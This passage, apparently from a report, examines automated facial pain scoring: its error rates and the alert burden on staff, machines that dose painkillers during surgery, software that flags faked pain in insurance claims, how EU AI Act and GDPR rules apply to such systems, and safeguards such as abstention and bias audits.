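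Without changing the software, staff can increase the share of flags that are correct by scoring people when pain is likely, such as just after turning them in bed. Raising the threshold also increases that share, but the system then misses more people in pain. For example, if a stricter threshold raised specificity to 95% and lowered sensitivity to 50%, then among 100 people with 10 in pain, the system would flag about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 90, so about half its flags would be correct.

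### Why repeated readings do not cure the error

A camera can score the same person many times a day. If errors were independent from one reading to the next, repeated scoring would prevent most missed cases, because a system that misses 20% of people in pain on one reading would miss only 0.8% of them on three readings in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

However, many errors come from the person's face and repeat with every reading. If 15 of every 100 people in pain never react visibly (the lower figure from the heat experiments), and the software catches 94% of the others on a single reading, its sensitivity is 80%. Three readings would catch nearly all of the 85 expressive people but none of the other 15, so sensitivity could not exceed 85% however many readings the software took.

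If a single flag is enough to trigger an action, repeated readings make a false alarm more likely. With a 20% chance of a false flag on each reading and independent errors, a person without pain has a 49% chance of at least one false flag in three readings. Requiring two flags out of three cuts this to about 10%. But that rule doesn't help a resident whose deep frown lines look like lowered brows, because the software flags her every time.

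Repetition can also make an error look well supported. If twenty-four entries of "no pain" in one day all come from the same still face, they are little better evidence than one entry.

### From a note in the record to a machine that acts

The harm from a wrong score depends on how much a person still decides after seeing it:

| Use of the score | What a person still decides | Cost of a false high score | Cost of a false low score |
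|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the record | Everything | Staff may later treat pain that was never there | A doctor may reduce a painkiller the patient needs |
| Alert | Whether to come, and what to do | A wasted visit, and slower responses to later alerts | Nobody comes |
| Suggested dose | Whether to give it | An unnecessary drug, with its side effects | Too little pain relief |
| Machine that acts alone | Nothing, unless someone intervenes | Overdose, or an exercise stopped for no reason | Untreated pain, or a machine that keeps pushing |

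A pain score saved as a note can influence treatment even though nobody has to act on it, because a doctor reviewing a resident's medication may see only a month of scores and not the resident's face. A score can also become an instruction, as in the UK care homes where a PainChek score can automatically create a task for staff.

False alerts take up staff time. If the system in the first example scored its 100 patients once an hour, and each false alert took a nurse five minutes, the 18 false alerts would use up 90 minutes of nursing time every hour, which no ward could keep up. Nurses who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or switch the alarms off, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. The harm to patients the software misses depends on whether the alerts replace nurses' usual rounds. Nurses may still find the two missed people on their rounds, but those two lose their best chance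 of help if the ward cuts the rounds because it has a camera.

The evidence favours using a high score to prompt a check on the person, but not using a low score to skip one. Prkachin and Hammal cite research describing facial expression as a "late signaling system", meaning that pain is probably significant by the time it shows on the face. They also cite a substantial literature showing that observers underestimate the pain that people's behaviour shows.

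Suggesting a dose adds a danger because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when their own judgement would have been better, which researchers call automation bias. Doctors reading scans have made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided because they followed incorrect software, and a tired nurse with no second opinion could do the same. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it.

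Choosing a dose from a facial score also involves two uncertain steps: estimating the patient's pain and deciding how much medication it calls for. Even with the strongest correlation in the pooled studies of pain behaviour, an estimate of a patient's rating would typically be wrong by 2 points out of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of patients' ratings would differ from the estimate by more than that, enough to move someone from mild to moderate pain. The right dose also depends on things a face doesn't show, such as kidney function, breathing and the opioids the patient already takes. Even PainChek, which combines facial analysis with a carer's observations, has FDA permission only for adjunctive use.

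### Machines that give painkillers

No system known to be in use gives a drug based on facial expressions alone. The closest examples work during surgery and use signals from the heart and circulation.

The University Hospital of Lille in France developed software that gives remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, without waiting for the anaesthetist to decide. It responds to the analgesia nociception index (ANI), the heart-rhythm score that performed worse than facial expression in the study of patients recovering from stomach surgery. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the software in 52 adults who had burn surgery between 2018 and 2022. Because the patients were unconscious, the software was responding only to nociception.

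More often, the monitor gives a number and the anaesthetist chooses the dose. In several trials, patients treated this way usually received less opioid during the operation than patients given standard care, but they did not reliably have less pain afterwards.

The most encouraging results come from the nociception level index (NOL), which combines several bodily signals. Meijer, Honing and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced postoperative pain using Nociception Level-guided fentanyl dosing during sevoflurane anaesthesia*, reported less pain after abdominal surgery in a trial of 50 patients. Meijer also co-wrote the similarly positive pooled analysis by van der Wal and colleagues, so the two results may share some patients. Other NOL trials were less positive. *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption?* describes an 80-patient trial in which guidance cut remifentanil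 use by 28% but made no significant difference to pain or opioid use after surgery. In *Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course*, which compared two groups of 29 patients having breast surgery, guidance also reduced opioid use during the operation but did not change nausea, how soon patients were ready to leave the recovery room, or lasting pain.

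Results for other monitors are just as mixed. *Analgesia Nociception Index Monitoring in Management of Perioperative Analgesia* reports that ANI guidance during knee replacements was associated with less remifentanil, lower pain scores and a shorter stay in recovery. *Influence of Surgical Pleth Index-Guided Versus Conventional Analgesia on Opioid Consumption* cites a study of weight-loss surgery in which ANI guidance reduced opioid use but not pain. In *Opioid administration guided by Surgical Pleth Index*, guidance by the Surgical Pleth Index, which a monitor calculates from the pulse in a finger, made no difference to pain, nausea, recovery time or opioid use during surgery. Those patients also had regional anaesthesia, which may have left little for the monitor to improve.

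These monitors also fail on some patients. In *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery*, NOL gave usable readings in roughly 85% of patients. Most failures involved people with irregular heartbeats, very small hands or severe obesity, and the signal sometimes dropped out in other patients. A machine that doses by itself has to stop or hand over to a person when it has no usable reading.

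An operating theatre is also the safest place to try automatic dosing, because an anaesthetist is watching, a ventilator can breathe for the patient, and remifentanil wears off within minutes. On an ordinary ward, repeated false high scores could lead to repeated doses of an opioid, which slows breathing. Hospitals already have pumps that give a dose when the patient presses a button. These are safer because a patient who becomes too drowsy stops pressing. A pump controlled by PSPI would lack this protection and could even give a drowsy patient more opioid, because closed eyes add a point to the score.

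A single needless stop during an exercise does far less harm than a needless dose of an opioid.

### Judging whether pain is genuine

A pain score can also count against the person. Insurers, employers and courts sometimes want to know whether someone is faking pain, and software that analyses facial expressions seems to offer a way to find out.

The promise that software can detect faked pain comes mainly from a study by Marian Bartlett, Gwen Littlewort, Mark Frank and Kang Lee. They filmed some people with a hand in ice water and others who only pretended to be in pain, then showed the clips to 205 observers in two experiments. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that untrained observers did no better than chance, trained ones were right 55% of the time, and software that tracked facial movements was right 85%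 of the time. The most useful clue was the mouth, which opened and closed too regularly when people were faking.

Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, describe the forerunner in more detail. Twenty-six students held a forearm in water at 20°C for a minute, did so again while pretending to be in pain, and then put the arm in water at 3°C. Given one example of real pain and one of faked pain, the software correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. The 170 observers were right 49% of the time.

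The researchers left out a second group of students, who felt the cold first and faked pain afterwards, because they considered remembering a recent pain "a fundamentally different task" from imagining an unknown one. People who exaggerate an insurance claim usually resemble this second group, because they have had a real injury and know what it felt like.

Others saw commercial uses at once. The university's announcement mentioned security, job screening and law, and Claims Journal (2014), a trade publication for insurance staff, said the program might one day catch claimants who exaggerate. The researchers had been more cautious in 2009, writing that detecting fakers was not their ultimate goal.

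Research since then has added little that would help decide a claim. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2020) lists a 2019 neural network by Tavakolian, Cruces and Hadid for the same task. In February 2026, *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* still cited only a few studies, and its main results were the 85% and 88% from the cold-water experiments. A January 2026 review, *Detection of Feigned Impairment of the Shoulder Due to External Incentives*, says AI will probably help detect faking but reports no clinical evidence for shoulder complaints. It also says that such systems detect "correlates of pain expression, not intent". It proposes training a system on real patients and on people told to fake, which would have the same weakness as the cold-water studies.

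Even with the 85% accuracy measured in the laboratory, the software would wrongly flag many honest people as faking. Suppose that 20 of 200 claimants are faking and that the error rate is 15% for both groups. The software would correctly flag 17 of the 20, but it would also flag 27 of the 180 honest claimants. Only 39% of the people flagged would be faking.

Errors would probably be more common with real claims. The students were healthy, had one minute of acute pain, and had no money at stake. Claimants often have chronic pain, which may show less on the face, and some exaggerate pain they really have, which the categories "real" and "fake" don't cover. In IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*, the pain researcher Katja Wiech worries that a method that compares faces with typical patterns may misclassify people who express real pain in an unusual way.

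The software also relies on differences between voluntary and involuntary movement, but people in real pain control their faces too. A patient who holds back a grimace in front of a doctor, or lets it show because her husband is there, may move her face in ways that look deliberate. People faking pain can read that opening the mouth at regular intervals gives them away.

The finding that people cannot spot faking also needs qualification. Jeffrey Cohn, who studies facial expressions at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the 2014 observers were students, not pain specialists, according to Macmillan Learning. But Littlewort and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians also judged pain poorly from the face. How researchers ask the question may matter more than expertise. Zanelli, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, showed 24 young women clips of genuine,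 faked and suppressed pain without asking them to detect deception. The women rated genuine pain as more painful and faked faces as more intense, so they picked up some of the difference.

Prkachin and Hammal accept that real and faked expressions of pain differ, but say the differences are mostly small and were found under highly artificial conditions. They conclude that forensic products of this kind would be "open to abuse and unlikely to be probative". An insurer or court that used the software to decide claims would have no evidence of its accuracy on claimants.

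### European law on reading pain

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has strict rules for emotion recognition, but these don't cover pain. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, defines such a system as software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. The definition excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue". It also excludes detecting an expression such as a frown, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion.

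The Act bans employers and schools from inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other emotion recognition as high-risk. Because of the exclusion, neither rule covers software that reports only pain, so the ban would not stop an employer from scoring warehouse workers for pain.

There is little scientific support for treating pain so differently from emotion. The Act's *Recital 44*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists several problems with emotion recognition. Expressions vary between cultures, situations and moments in one person's life, and the systems are unreliable, unspecific and hard to apply widely. Pain software has all of these problems too. IASP also defines pain as partly emotional.

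The boundary can also be hard to draw, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. The Iranian recovery-room system raises its pain score when a face looks frightened or angry, so it also infers emotions. Software that flags someone as faking pain arguably infers an intention to deceive, and the definition covers intentions. The exclusion for pain may therefore not cover either kind of system.

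Pain software can still be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act if it is a medical device. The article covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, when the product needs assessment by an outside body. The medical-device regulation is one of those laws, and it normally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires outside assessment. An app like PainChek would therefore probably qualify as high-risk. Its maker would have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and test accuracy.

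These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, such as law enforcement and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The law firm White & Case summarises the changes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

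Two further provisions could weaken the duties for pain software. A model on the market before the start date can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly, so a pain app launched in 2027 could be exempt for years. The Commission can also waive individual requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027.

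Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides much of the protection. *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights* (Pereira and Rodrigues, 2025) includes it among the EU laws that bear on emotion recognition, and it has no exclusion for pain. A pain score attached to a named person is health data. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care by professionals bound by confidentiality. Nursing homes would usually need the second exception, because people with advanced dementia cannot give valid consent.

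Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A pump that sets its own doses would come close to making such a decision, as would an insurer's program that rejects claims. The article allows exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but decisions based on health data require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to give explicit consent, so a fully automatic pump for them would be hard to justify without a specific law.

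Adding a person who approves every result may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold "genuineness" scores to insurers. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

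### The fitness app

A fitness app might use the phone's camera to monitor a user's face and lower the difficulty when it detects pain. If its maker sells it for well-being and makes no claim that it detects or manages an injury or illness, the app is probably not a medical device. It is also not an emotion recognition system, because it reports pain.

It is also unlikely to count as a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term, which now depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. Software intended only to assist users or optimise performance does not have a safety function. A component still qualifies if its failure endangers health, but the high-risk rules would then apply only if it belonged to a regulated product that needs outside assessment. A standalone phone app usually doesn't meet that condition.

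Different rules apply to a motorised training machine with the same software. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

Data protection and general consumer law still apply to the app. The maker needs a valid basis under Article 9, in practice usually the user's explicit consent, and must not mislead buyers about what the app can do. An injured user may also be able to claim compensation. The EU's new product-liability directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But none of these rules requires the maker to show before launch that the score tracks pain, or that the app can tell pain from effort. If the same program were sold to a physiotherapy clinic to guide treatment, it would need an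 outside assessment.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Asking the person about their pain before acting on a score is the easiest protection against wrong scores, though it takes staff time and means waking patients or interrupting an exercise. It is harder to make sure staff keep asking once the software gives them a score. A ward could hide the score until staff record the patient's answer or the reason they could not get one, but staff under pressure might then tick "unable to answer" too readily.

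Software can also abstain, giving no score when the face is not clearly visible or the result is close to the threshold. Take the first example again, with 10 of 100 people in pain, and suppose the system withholds its 30 least certain scores, 4 of them for people in pain. Among the other 70 people, it flags 5 of the 6 in pain and wrongly flags 6. If staff assess everyone who is flagged or has no score, and recognise pain in all who have it, they find 9 people in pain instead of 8, but they have to visit 41 people instead of 26.

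Abstaining also leaves staff with more work for some patients than for others. Patients with breathing tubes, people who turn away in pain, and Black patients whose faces a detector fails to find would get the fewest scores. If staff treated "no score" as "no pain", these groups would be worse off than with a poor score, so each abstention has to prompt someone to check the patient.

A personal baseline suits a patient whom staff follow over days, but staff have to record it when the patient is free of pain and keep it up to date. It does not help with people whose faces stay still when they are in pain, because their change from baseline is zero however severe the pain is.

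Another protection is to let the score trigger only actions that staff can easily undo. A high score could prompt a question, a change of position or a second assessment, and a robot could pause instead of ending the session. The drawback is that a patient in severe pain waits while someone confirms it, and a robot that pauses at each grimace breaks up the exercise. Drugs need particular care because many opioids act for hours, during which a frail person may fall. Stopping a painkiller because of low scores is also hard to undo if the patient cannot ask for it back.

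Finally, a hospital or care home can log errors and compare them between groups. To record the software's misses, staff have to check some people it did not flag. In the first example, 74 people have no flag and 2 of them are in pain. If staff check 10 of the 74 at random, they have a 75% chance of finding neither.

Researchers would need about 80 people in pain from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one group and 60% in the other. Where 10% of residents are in pain, that means assessing about 800 residents per group, far more than one nursing home has. When people can rate their own pain, their rating should be the standard for judging the score.

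The EU's Omnibus permits such checks by letting the makers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect harmful bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, secure the records, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass the data to other parties, so homes relying on this permission could not simply pool their residents' records to get a large enough sample. The new provision does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, such as the fitness app.
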